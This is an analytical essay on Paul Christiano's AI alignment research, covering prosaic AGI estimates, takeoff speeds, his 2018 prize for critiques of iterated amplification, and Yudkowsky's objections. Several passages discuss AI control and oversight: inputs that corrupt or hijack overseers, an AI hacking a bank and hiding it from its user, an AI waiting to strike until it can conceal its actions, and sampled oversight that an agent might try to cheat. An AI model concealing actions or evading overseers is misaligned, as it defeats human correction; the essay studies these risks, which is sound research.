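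He also put a limit on how much the missing details could matter. Suppose the worst case, in which every possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and let *p* be the probability of the likeliest design. A researcher who works on that design now has a probability *p* of working on the right one. A researcher who knew the design in advance would be certain to. So the knowledge multiplies the expected value of an hour's work by at most

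1/*p*.

If the most likely design has a probability *p* of 25%, knowing the design makes an hour of work at most four times as valuable. Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were large-scale choices about architecture. There are relatively few of these, so *p* shouldn't be tiny.

A commenter asked whether the formula should use the *least* likely design instead. Suppose there are four designs, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and researchers divide their effort in the same proportions. If the 10% design turns out to be the real one, they can move all their effort to it, for a tenfold speed-up. Christiano replied that he was thinking about the first extra unit of effort, which should go to the most likely design. In this example, that unit has a 40% chance of being useful, so knowing the design in advance makes it 2.5 times as valuable. He added that an unlucky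 researcher's actual impact could be radically lower.

The commenter answered that a whole field would spread its effort to reduce this risk, and Christiano didn't dispute it. Both calculations are correct, but the tenfold figure describes one unlucky outcome, while Christiano's is an expectation over all possible outcomes. Even for the divided field, the expected gain is a factor of only about 3.3, because on average 30% of its effort goes to the right design (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.3).

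In *The Steering Problem*, Christiano gave a reason not to wait, even if starting early means a fourfold loss. Under the heading "Nine women can't make a baby in one month," he argued that if the problem turns out to be hard, hiring more researchers may not make up for a late start.

However, the bound holds only if the real design is on the researchers' list. If AGI depends on an idea nobody has had, work on every listed design could be nearly worthless. Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI excludes this possibility, so the bound can't help show that researchers should focus on prosaic AGI.

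### From 10% to the largest focus

Christiano gave two reasons for making prosaic AGI the field's main focus, even though it might have little more than a 10% chance of happening. First, whatever AGI people build will probably use many of the same techniques, so work on the prosaic case should carry over. Second, he thought a concrete model was one of the best ways to make progress, even if at least one big change in how people thought about AI was sure to come.

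The other reason was timing. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on alignment, so each hour of work matters more. Christiano guessed that an hour matters perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as it does if AI arrives later, "just based on simple heuristics" about diminishing returns. AI that arrives soon is also much more likely to be prosaic, since there will have been less time for new ideas.

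The essay doesn't combine these numbers, but an example shows what the tenfold weight can do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives within 15 years, that early AGI has a 40% chance of being prosaic and that later AGI has a 5% chance. The overall probability of prosaic AGI is then

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 12%.

Now count each hour of work as ten times as valuable in the early cases. The prosaic share of the total value is

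(10 × 0.08 + 0.04) / (10 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 30%.

This could be the largest single share if the rest is divided among many possibilities too vague to work on. But the result depends heavily on the multiplier, the least certain number in the essay. With a multiplier of two, the prosaic share is only 17%.

Christiano also thought the work could turn out to be worthless, mainly if alignment was very easy. In that case, researchers should be able to solve it quickly and move on to other things.

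### "Problem X can't be solved"

Some researchers, "especially at MIRI", thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that people would be in deep trouble if they built AGI before understanding intelligence much better. This view was much of the reason for MIRI's work on agent foundations. Christiano gave two replies.

Christiano's first point was that the arguments for infeasibility were nowhere near rigorous enough to justify a high probability. Calling a problem unsolvable means claiming that every possible solution fails, including those nobody has thought of. He compared this to claiming that nobody can break into a computer system, a kind of claim that has a poor record.

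The comparison also weakens Christiano's argument. Someone who says that an AI is aligned is making the same kind of claim, that no situation will make it misbehave, and Christiano's own schemes would eventually have to meet that standard. And MIRI didn't need to show that a solution was impossible, because it would be bad enough if people were unlikely to find one in time.

His second and stronger reply is that if the problem is infeasible, that is extremely important to know. In that case, people couldn't quickly catch up on alignment after building AGI, so they would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano thought AI researchers probably wouldn't seriously consider a different approach to AI, or start talking seriously about coordination, without very strong evidence that the problem was infeasible. So a pessimist has reason to study the prosaic case too, since even a failed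 attempt might show exactly why the problem is so hard.

In an online discussion about making safe versions of existing AI designs, Christiano said he expected a clear answer. Researchers would probably find either a general method or a particular design they couldn't align, with an argument for why they couldn't. He thought one example in the discussion might already be an insurmountable obstacle to his most ambitious goal. But research can also produce years of partial successes that neither side finds decisive, and he didn't say what to conclude from those.

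A later post, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, makes a version of the pessimistic argument. It says that developers want AI that can steer the future towards a narrow target, such as a cure for cancer, over a long period, and it treats this ability as inseparable from caring about outcomes. It also argues that developers "grow" these minds rather than design them, and that minds grown this way don't care about what people ask them to care about. This argument is about what will happen by default and doesn't rule out every possible training method, so Christiano's first reply still applies, but it gives a reason to expect the simple methods to fail.

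### Counting the probabilities

The second of Christiano's three habits is giving explicit probabilities, and "Prosaic AI alignment" is the natural place to look for it. He republished the essay in *Iterated Amplification* (2018), a sequence of 23 posts, 21 of which he wrote. The preface, *The Steering Problem*, "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" and "Prosaic AI alignment" serve as a small sample of those 21. The count covers the full text of each post and includes every number that expresses how likely something is, but not multipliers, proportions or formulas.

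| Post | Numerical probabilities |
| --- | --- |
| Preface | 0 |
| *The Steering Problem* | 0 |
| "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" | 0 |
| "Prosaic AI alignment" | 3 |

Two of the three figures are the ranges for the imaginary forecaster of 1990. Christiano gave only "over 10%" as his own probability, and it is a lower bound. The sample covers four of the 21 posts, all from the opening of the sequence, so the more technical posts may differ.

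These posts rarely give numerical probabilities and often use verbal ones instead. In the prosaic essay alone, Christiano wrote of "a significant risk of trouble", an "unreasonably high chance of really bad outcomes" and things that were "very likely". He gave a figure of up to 50% for his programme's prospects in the 2017 slides, which aren't part of the sequence.

Words like these can hide a change of mind. In *The Steering Problem* (2014), Christiano wrote that people "probably won't reproduce human abilities in the next few decades". In "Prosaic AI alignment" (2016), he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years, if prosaic AGI is possible. He republished both in November 2018, about a week apart. The two statements are consistent if "probably" means 80% and "significant" means 20%, but he may also have changed his mind between 2014 and 2016, and readers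 can't tell which without numbers.

### "Takeoff speeds"

Christiano used numbers differently in "Takeoff speeds", an essay he posted on 24 February 2018 about whether AI will transform the world gradually or all at once. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% growth a year, and doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

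Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that it's easier to build a worse version of something, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. So he expected a weaker AI to cause perhaps 50% growth in a year before a stronger one caused 100%, probably with years between the two rather than months or decades.

The best counterargument Christiano knew was that humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees, though the two are closely related. He replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make every version useful. He also argued that the more probable this explanation is, the weaker the jump is as evidence that intelligence is special. For example, if there was a one-in-two chance that evolution would produce such a jump for this reason even if intelligence is an ordinary technology, the jump can at most double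 the odds that intelligence is special. Christiano didn't say how probable he thought his explanation was.

The figures in these passages mostly make the prediction precise rather than show how confident Christiano was in it. When a critic questioned how sure his model's predictions were, he put about 30% on a fast takeoff, meaning a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and perhaps 10–20% on the "crazier" kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined.

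Yudkowsky commented on the essay passage by passage in September 2021, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains the comments and the conversation that followed. Christiano had described a fast takeoff as growth that jumps from 3% a year to 3,000%. Yudkowsky rejected this description of the view. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies.

Yudkowsky also thought the basic argument was invalid, because a technology with 95% of the ideas may not have even 10% of the effect. He argued that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing will wait to strike until it can hide everything. Even a very capable AI might not affect economic output for years, because regulation can delay products such as vaccines long after they are designed.

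The numbers helped by giving Christiano and Yudkowsky a disagreement about something people could eventually observe, which is unusual in arguments about AI. Yudkowsky was happy to argue that there would be no four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, as long as an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling. But the essay didn't persuade him. He thought Christiano had hidden a very specific prediction behind the claim that smooth progress is the default.

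### The estimate ten years later

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are large neural networks. Developers train them by gradient descent to predict enormous amounts of text and other data, then train them further with reinforcement learning. Researchers have had many good ideas since 2016, including the transformer, the network design behind most of these systems, but they haven't needed a new theory of how intelligence works. Much of the progress has come from scaling up known methods, as Christiano thought it might. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

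People still disagree about whether any of these systems counts as AGI, so the event that Christiano put at over 10% may not quite have happened. It now looks much more likely than 10%, which is consistent with his estimate, since "over 10%" could mean 90%. This counts in his favour against anyone who would have said 1%, because he gave at least ten times as much probability to what now seems to be happening. His argument only required that the possibility be too likely to ignore, and he was right about that.

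Christiano was partly right about the method. Reinforcement learning is important, but AI systems first gained most of their general ability by learning to predict what people write, which is closer to imitation. His timing also looks reasonable. His window of 10 to 20 years began in November 2026, and his remark about "the next few decades" in *The Steering Problem* now looks too cautious.

His second premise, that nobody would know how to align such a system, has held up fairly well. Developers can train today's models to be helpful to most users most of the time, which is more than Christiano could point to in 2016, but they lack reliable methods for much more powerful systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 461* (June 2026) that people need better alignment techniques before they can be confident about AI that improves itself. The issue's title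 includes the words "Alignment is not on track". Clark welcomed Sequent, a new organisation working on the problem, partly because it was independent enough to raise the alarm if it thought the leading companies were doing something dangerous.

If prosaic AGI arrives soon, it will support one of Christiano's forecasts but count against another, that takeoff will be slow. The world economy is still growing by only a few per cent a year, far too slowly to double in four years. A LessWrong commenter argued that anyone who expects AGI within a few years should therefore expect what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. Another view in the same discussion is that the question of fast or slow takeoff was too simple, because people had pictured AI improving at everything together, and it has turned out to be much better at some tasks than at others.

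## The 2018 prize for arguments against the approach

On 8 March 2018, in *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to alignment, which centred on iterated amplification, was "doomed". He had been publishing objections to his own proposals since his 2014 essay on approval-directed agents.

Anyone could enter by posting a link in the comments by 20 April, even to work they had already published. Christiano would divide at least $10,000 among his one to three favourite entries, and he didn't promise that his decisions would be defensible. He also said the contest wasn't meant to be fair. He hadn't explained his ideas clearly, so even if they were completely wrong, it might not be easy to say why.

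### What counted as doom

Christiano already knew that his approach had plenty of possible problems, so he was most excited about criticism that "plays both sides", in which the critic finds a problem, tries the natural repairs and shows that they systematically fail. In "Prosaic AI alignment" he had complained that people who call a problem unsolvable rarely justify such a sweeping claim. Now he was asking critics to justify one, though informally. He made this easier by letting them imagine strange situations and unlikely adversaries, because he wanted a method that people could know would work under extremely pessimistic assumptions.

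When a participant asked for examples of such arguments, Christiano listed three that had already changed his mind, none of which used heavy mathematics. One was an earlier comment by the same participant, which he said had "forced me to lower my overall goals". In another, a post about an idealised method of prediction, Jessica Taylor argued that one way of making the method safe fails completely if a single weight is slightly wrong. The third came partly from discussions with people at MIRI and left him pessimistic about one way of making learned systems reliable.

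Another participant asked how much extra cost would doom the approach. Christiano wanted the extra cost of aligning an AI to grow more slowly than the cost of the AI itself. If an unaligned AI costs C and the aligned version costs C + E, then E/C should approach zero as C grows. If E were the square root of C, for example, an AI that costs 10,000 units would need 100 more (1%), and one that costs a million would need 1,000 more (0.1%). If someone showed that E would always be as large as C, or ten times as large, he would be pessimistic and the argument would qualify for the prize. If E grew faster than C, he would consider the approach doomed.

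Christiano also listed six obstacles that he thought might kill the approach:

- Some important parts of human thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person, but impossible to break safely into smaller parts.
- Amplification may not get around the problems MIRI studies. It may work only if researchers first reach a much deeper understanding of how effective thinking works.
- Amplification may multiply some errors, or some harmful optimisation, in ways that people can't easily control.
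- Corrigibility may be an incoherent idea. Even if it makes sense, it may be too hard to learn, give too little protection against an AI's mistaken predictions, or get lost during amplification.
- It may be impossible to guarantee that an AI behaves safely in the worst case, whatever input it receives.
- Informed oversight may be impossible even if amplification works well, most likely when the overseer has to judge which behaviour would be catastrophic.

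Christiano gave awards to three people, who had all written about a safeguard he called security amplification, which he had added to the scheme in October 2016.

### Why the overseer sees so little

People who answer questions have to read them, and some messages could corrupt the reader, for instance with a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail. A large HCH tree can involve more than 12 million consultations. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting someone, at least one person would almost certainly be corrupted and could pass the message on.

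Security amplification means making a system harder to corrupt with bad inputs than the people in it are. Christiano proposed to do this by having each person read only very short messages, while letting them pass longer material along without looking at it. If there are few enough possible messages, researchers can check that none of them is dangerous. Christiano guessed that a hundred million possible messages would probably be safe and that 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. Saunders calculated that with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, these figures correspond to phrases of two words and seven words.

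William Saunders won $2,000 for explaining what this constraint implies. With so few possible messages, someone could write down the person's answer to each one and replace the person with the resulting table. So if a huge system of lookup tables couldn't do a task, Christiano's scheme couldn't either. Saunders pointed out that under the new limits, people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from that. Many readers had instead pictured an overseer who thinks about a question for 15 minutes to a day, using ordinary common sense.

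Saunders also warned readers against counting the same evidence twice. A reader who finds the scheme plausible because they imagine an overseer with common sense should not become more confident because Christiano is optimistic too, since his optimism was about the version with tiny messages.

Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an argument that limiting each person's view may not protect the system as a whole. A system is "Turing complete" if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. People passing messages can form such a system, for example by keeping the contents of a computer's memory in one message and its current position in another. Langlois noted that systems often become Turing complete by accident and that attackers exploit this. In return-oriented programming, an attacker makes a computer do something new by stringing together fragments of code already on it. Similarly,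 a carefully designed input might get the whole system to run an attacker's program, even though no one in it read anything harmful.

Saunders added that people might have to accept this risk and hope that such inputs are hard to find. Showing each person very little makes that person more secure, but it may also make the system worse at noticing an attack. Langlois didn't show that an attacker could take control of any particular system, since a system that can run any program won't necessarily run one that a stranger sends it. Christiano described the argument as an "intuition pump" for why security amplification is harder than people might think, which seems right.

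### Wei Dai's argument

Christiano gave the largest award, $5,000, to Wei Dai for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion around it. Wei Dai was a computer engineer who had long written about decision theory on LessWrong. Christiano's scheme needs an overseer who tries to help the user and keep the user in control, and amplification has to preserve this attitude. Wei Dai argued that amplification might not preserve it if the overseer sees only small pieces of a task.

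Wei Dai compared corrigibility to translation. A bilingual person can translate a sentence well without being able to explain how, because the knowledge is stored in the connections in their brain and they can use it only by reading the sentence. If you split the sentence among several people, none of them can make full use of what they know.

Being helpful may work the same way. According to Wei Dai, a helpful person uses everything they know about people to picture the user and understand the request. They then look for a course of action that balances the request against the user's values and, most importantly, keeps the user in control. People can't fully explain how they do this either. Christiano had accepted that his limits would produce an "impoverished overseer" who could respond only to the billion most common queries and would lose some of a person's abilities. Wei Dai thought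 this overseer would probably also lose too much of its corrigibility, taking ambiguous requests literally without noticing that they were ambiguous.

Wei Dai then tried the natural repair, as the contest asked. Christiano had suggested that the system could learn from outside sources, such as human translators, what its overseer couldn't teach it. Perhaps it could learn how to be helpful in the same way. But if the overseer contributes little more than an ability to follow literal instructions, it's unclear why people shouldn't use ordinary machine learning on the same sources. The system may also corrupt the outside people and learn the wrong lesson if it shows them a lot at once, but if it shows them very little, it won't get the knowledge it needs.

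Christiano had some evidence that small pieces can achieve more than one might expect. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows, and the judge can look at only one pixel. One debater might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then support this with a claim about the lines around the left ear, and so on until they disagree about a single pixel. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggested to him that amplification could classify images. This is encouraging, but a picture is made of pixels, and it isn't clear what the smallest parts of a judgment about a person would be.

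Saunders suggested that AI researchers could spend a long time preparing instructions to help the overseer notice ambiguities. Wei Dai replied that people who apply such instructions to tiny inputs are "human transistors", and asked why not just write the program instead. Christiano partly accepted the point. He thought that if iterated amplification worked, there was about a 50% chance that it would start from an algorithm people had written. Amplification would then make that very slow program fast enough to compete.

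This brings Christiano closer to MIRI than he had seemed, because someone would have to write down explicitly how to reason well. He said he would support MIRI's work much more if he thought it was making the best possible progress towards such an algorithm. But he didn't think decision theory was a good approach, because a successful system would need to be able to put off such questions.

### What "corrigibility" meant

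Christiano's main answer was that he was asking for less than Wei Dai thought. In Wei Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI hacks into a bank undetected because it doesn't know the user would consider this wrong. Wei Dai counted this as a failure of corrigibility, but Christiano called it a failure of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. To do that, an AI has to actively work against its user, which Christiano thought was much easier to rule out than every possible misunderstanding.

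He had explained why he cared about this in *Corrigibility*, a June 2017 post that applied the idea behind his crater of good-enough behaviours to AI systems that design their own successors. Even an AI with a rough idea of its user's preferences will try to make its successors understand them better, so he pictured such systems walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small errors don't make them fall. This was an important reason for his optimism about amplification, because each step only had to stay in the ravine and didn't have to preserve human values exactly.

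One of Christiano's examples shows how dividing up a task can lead to a bad result even when everyone working on it means well. Suppose the overseer wants to know what to do for the user, and divides this into two questions: what are the user's values, and which action is best according to those values? Whoever gets the second question receives a description of the values, V, and looks for the action that scores highest. But V is only a guess, and if it's slightly wrong, the best plan according to V may be to keep information from the user. Christiano recommended asking what to do *given that V is a best guess* about the user's values, which leaves a reason to check with the user.

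Wei Dai's misreading was understandable, because *Corrigibility* begins with a list of things that Christiano wanted AI to help him do, including "make better decisions and clarify my preferences", and then calls an agent corrigible if it has these properties. Wei Dai had concluded that a corrigible AI must understand people nearly as well as a human does. Christiano explained that he had meant an AI that helps with these things as well as its abilities allow. Wei Dai offered to publish a correction and asked him to complete the sentence "It actually means ___." Christiano replied that even his new explanation wasn't exactly right, and that he didn't have a simple definition.

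He did think a good definition of corrigibility might exist. In *Corrigibility* he put the chance at "maybe 50–50" that there is a clean concept that people can state in advance and that plays an important role in analysing AI systems. This is one of the few numerical probabilities he gave for his own ideas, and it concerns the concept his optimism relied on most.

After Christiano explained that he meant "corrigible" in a narrower sense, Wei Dai no longer had a strong intuition about whether an impoverished overseer could be corrigible. But the narrower sense makes corrigibility less valuable, because a corrigible AI can still hack a bank. Wei Dai asked whether an AI built this way could ever learn to understand people well enough to attract users and protect their interests against less scrupulous competitors. Christiano hoped amplification would make it more competent, but he wasn't optimistic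 about finding a starting point that was already good at this.

The main disagreement was about how often a well-meaning AI would make a catastrophic mistake. Another participant thought this would happen by default, and compared such an AI to a new chief executive who has plenty of business experience but doesn't share the founder's vision and ruins the company. Christiano thought such mistakes would be rare. He argued that it might take incredible sophistication to know which binding agreements are good, but very little to notice that an agreement which constrains everything you will ever do is a big deal and that you should ask first. This is a good answer for dangers that are easy to recognise as important, but it doesn't help much with a decision whose importance neither the AI nor its user notices.

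### "Hardest to understand"

During this exchange, Christiano said he was conflicted about how much to publish at an early stage, because his ideas were vague and changed frequently. He had settled on publishing a medium amount because the benefits seemed large. He recognised that readers were responding to ideas that kept changing, and apologised for the trouble this caused.

Wei Dai answered that Christiano's writings on alignment tended to be the "hardest to understand and easiest to misunderstand" of those by anyone Wei Dai had talked with at length online. Wei Dai wanted Christiano to give more detail and try harder to anticipate how readers might go wrong. Medium made things worse because readers had to click on each comment to see it and couldn't easily find the questions Christiano had already answered.

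Other entrants had similar difficulties. Saunders had also misread the example about the user's values, and Wei Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had probably been confused by it. Christiano agreed that he had been sloppy. Stuart Armstrong, who had argued with him about ALBA, entered a critique of amplification that left out corrigibility. After Wei Dai pointed this out, Armstrong argued in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that a strong form of corrigibility would require people to work out human values first. Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely.

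Part of the trouble was that Christiano had changed the scheme without replacing his old descriptions of it. In March 2016 Wei Dai described the first agent to him as something like a digital copy of a person who thinks for a day, and Christiano didn't object. Security amplification came seven months later and made the early agents far less human. Wei Dai wished Christiano had written a post saying, in big letters, "WARNING: Throw out all your old intuitions!"

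### What the contest changed

The contest seems to have changed the proposal very little. Christiano called Wei Dai's post a "reasonable but not decisive" objection to his thinking at the time, and said that Saunders won for clarifying the scheme rather than for a new observation. None of the winners showed that the proposal could not be fixed.

An entry that won nothing drew one of his larger concessions. Its writer pointed out that as the agents become more capable, they face new kinds of questions, and nobody can test today's agents on questions that only later ones will meet. Christiano agreed with the basic point. He was optimistic that people could train an agent that never made an irreversible mistake, but said that this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme". He also told Wei Dai there was a significant risk that he would become very pessimistic about the pure version of his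 approach. (Yudkowsky wrote a long critique during the contest too, and Christiano replied to it in detail.)

The discussion was friendly, but so were Christiano's earlier exchanges with Wei Dai and MIRI's researchers, so the prize probably had little effect on the tone. It did change some readers' views, though in different directions. Wei Dai became less sure of the objection that had won the prize. Saunders became more nervous about the scheme after understanding it better, but still thought it might produce useful ideas. Wei Dai also wanted to contribute to the research, but said this was hard without knowing what Christiano's words meant.

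The prize most clearly affected how Christiano explained his ideas. He said the entries had shown him where he could communicate more clearly, and his conversations with Wei Dai led him to write "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", which distinguishes between an AI trying to do what its operator wants and succeeding at it. But when he republished *Corrigibility* in November 2018, it still had the list and the definition that had misled Wei Dai, with no note about the misunderstanding. In 2020 another reader wrote a long guide to the programme, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, and called it a "best guess" that might be wrong.

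## Yudkowsky's critique of May 2018 and Christiano's replies

On 16 March 2018, eight days after Christiano announced his prize, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long summary of why he thought iterated amplification wouldn't work. He barely edited it afterwards. MIRI (2018) published it on its blog on 19 May as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs.

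Yudkowsky warned readers that he might be criticising his own misunderstanding of Christiano's scheme. The scheme has many settings, such as how clever the first agents are, how long each one runs and exactly how one agent copies another. When Yudkowsky raised an objection in conversation, Christiano's answer usually seemed to make some other difficulty worse. Yudkowsky couldn't see any single combination of settings that made the whole scheme work.

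### Good people in a bad machine

ALBA's bootstrapping lemma holds that a large system made of aligned agents is itself aligned. Yudkowsky thought this was false as a general rule, and expected Christiano to agree. He used the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. In Yudkowsky's view, the whole room can understand Chinese even if the person doesn't, but then the person can't express their own taste when the room orders from a restaurant. Similarly, an agent can apply its good intentions only to what it understands.

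Christiano had once described to Yudkowsky a system of people who each work for one day and pass one another's phone numbers around, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and challenged Christiano to explain how it could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly a slope is changing. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, the full table of second derivatives has a trillion entries, but the method can use them without writing the table out.

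The workers in Yudkowsky's example start the day knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. He chose the method because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for an engineer to use. The only way he could see for the workers to succeed was to carry out the steps of an AI program that none of them understood, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Their goodness would then make no difference, because they couldn't tell whether anyone was using the method for good or evil.

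Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on the rule that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that doesn't introduce it, and repeat. A commenter said that such optimisation pressure is always present, even among ordinary people, and accused him of self-delusion. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove the pressure and had never claimed to have done so. He said it could come from the methods people use to stay competitive, ideas that spread through the system because they are good at spreading, and agents that occasionally start scheming.

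This reply makes the claim more modest, but the scheme now depends almost entirely on the second step. If the workers couldn't solve a problem themselves, they might set up a search for whatever answer they would rate highest. Yudkowsky expected such a search to find answers that manipulated the workers. Christiano agreed that this would put him "back to square one". So the scheme works only if people can split up hard problems without using a search they can't control. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, calls this an open question. It also gives an example of failure in which one group of agents decides that YouTube can earn more by getting more views, and a second group, which doesn't know why anyone wants the views, counts each one three times.

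In the comments, Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, each working for a week, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. The commenter he was arguing with thought they probably could, which isn't surprising, since together they would put in about 1,900 years of work. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though they would have about 190 years between them. Ten minutes isn't long enough to learn what the others have found and add to it.

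Christiano answered that nobody needs to learn all of it. If the theory is that the world satisfies conditions A and B, one person can be responsible for A and another for B. He claimed that people can divide up anything they can write down formally, and that a mathematician's intuition is mainly a faster way to reach conclusions that the formal steps would also reach. This is plausible for checking a proof but less so for deciding which theory to try, and Christiano conceded that brute-force search might have to replace a flash of insight. He hoped that the workers could at least judge the results of the search securely. Another commenter thought he was only passing the problem on to whoever designs the method for combining the pieces, and that designing it was as hard as the original problem.

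Christiano proposed to settle the matter by experiment. In 2018 he thought there was a good chance that within "something like 1-2 years" there would be good demonstrations of people breaking down tasks like Yudkowsky's into tiny pieces without acting as parts of a computer. When a reader asked two years later whether the demonstrations had appeared, Christiano said he thought not. He was happy with the progress on some easier physics questions, but it was much slower than he had hoped. He said he had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done, and he invited the reader to check again in a year and count a lack of improvement as further evidence. The missed forecast is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though not proof of it.

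### A score from outside

Christiano had offered AlphaGo as a model of amplification. The program searches through possible continuations of a game, and a network learns to predict what the search would find. The next search uses the improved network, so it finds better moves, and the network learns from those. Amplification works in much the same way, by running many copies of an agent and training a new agent to match them.

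Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out the rules of Go, which keep AlphaGo's training on course by determining who has won. He imagined a different program, a network that improves its choice of move a little each time it runs on its own previous state. Someone could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 rounds, run that network for another 200, and repeat. If the original network stops improving after a while, this only gets the program to its final choice of move sooner, and nothing in the procedure can detect that the move is bad.

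Amplification has no outside score either, and that is partly deliberate. The system is supposed to keep the values of the people it starts from, so their judgment has to be the standard. Yudkowsky argued that this choice also limits the system's ability, because it can become very clever only if its starting agents would become very clever given unlimited time. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he believed people would eventually arrive at good enough answers, even if each had only a short time.

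Yudkowsky was fairly sympathetic to the proposal if the simulated people were long-lived. He thought a civilisation of Paul Christianos "could do nice things". But as he understood it, each simulated person could run for only a day, because training needs many examples and nobody could collect enough month-long ones. He also understood that the first agents would be less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

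Real civilisations build up knowledge that no single member has, which supports Christiano, but their members have decades to learn from one another. Christiano did not argue much for his belief about short-lived people, and the slow progress of the later experiments did little to support it.

### X and only X

Suppose developers ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program, check that it solves cubes and count its moves, so they can easily train an AI to write good ones. But the program might also make the computer's memory chips emit mobile phone signals. The developers have no comparable test that the program does only X, solving cubes, and not also some hidden Y that nobody thought to look for.

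Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. It gives careless developers an advantage, since they can train on the simple test and stop there, while careful ones have to solve new problems first. He thought it was solvable, but that it was one of a group of difficulties that would very plausibly add two years to a safe project.

Yudkowsky was excited by Christiano's work largely because he thought it offered a way around this problem. If an AI copies a person exactly, its output has the same properties as the person's output would, with no hidden additional ones. Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano himself reasonably aligned, and said he would be more or less happy to give him "the keys to the universe", expecting to get them back.

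Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but said he didn't think it was plausible and wasn't relying on it. His solution was first to use informed oversight to catch actions that serve some hidden purpose, and then to look for situations in which the agent would behave especially badly, or for proof that there weren't any. He thought both steps were hard, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

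The FAQ describes how the oversight could work without costing too much. The overseer thoroughly examines only a random sample of the agent's actions, but punishes it very severely for anything subversive. If the overseer examines 1% of actions, and the agent would gain G by cheating undetected, cheating doesn't pay as long as the penalty is greater than

0.99 × G / 0.01 = 99G.

This works only if a thorough examination would reveal the cheating. An examiner who doesn't know that memory chips can transmit radio signals may study the program for a week and still approve it. The arithmetic reduces the effort oversight takes, but someone still has to solve the problem of informed oversight first.

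In the comments, another reader quoted Yudkowsky making the same comparison with natural selection as Soares, to show that training may not produce the right X at all. Christiano answered that evolution involved no effort to keep humans to a single goal, whereas AI developers can test an agent in cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes would lead to different behavior, with the help of a system nearly as clever as the one in training. He also thought that training an AI to be corrigible is more like breeding animals for docility than breeding them to care about one exact goal. He wrote that there was a reasonable chance people could already breed "docile superhumans" by known methods. Docility is a better comparison, since breeders have produced docile animals, but none of those animals was cleverer than its breeder, and Yudkowsky was worried about AI that is cleverer than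 its developers.

### How good a copy?

Yudkowsky also argued that it is harder for an AI to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. For example, a program that could beat Honinbo Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, would be easier to build than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. Similarly, a person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. So an AI that could pass for a particular human under any examination would probably be smarter than any human.

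Anyone who wants to use such an AI as the first building block of a safe system then needs an extremely powerful AI before the scheme can start, and the scheme can't have made that AI safe. Yudkowsky asked why someone who had another way to make it safe wouldn't use that instead.

With a looser copy, it matters how the copy differs from the original. Yudkowsky was happy with a copy of Christiano whose IQ was five points lower, if anyone could be sure that this was the only difference. He was much less happy with a copy that merely passes for human in conversation, because it could have any purpose that a human wouldn't notice.

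Christiano said he "totally" agreed that he couldn't depend on perfect imitation. His agents might be bad copies that "mess up all over the place", as long as their mistakes made them less competent rather than hostile. According to the FAQ, imitation mainly serves to get each new agent started, and most of the assurance that the agent is aligned comes from rewards and from questioning it about its reasoning. Christiano wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if informed oversight or reliable training turned out to be impossible.

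So Yudkowsky's argument defeats a scheme built on imitation alone, which wasn't Christiano's scheme. But it still leaves a great deal depending on two problems that nobody had solved. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 online chat. He predicted that a fast system trained to match a slow one would differ from it in places, because gradient descent is imperfect.

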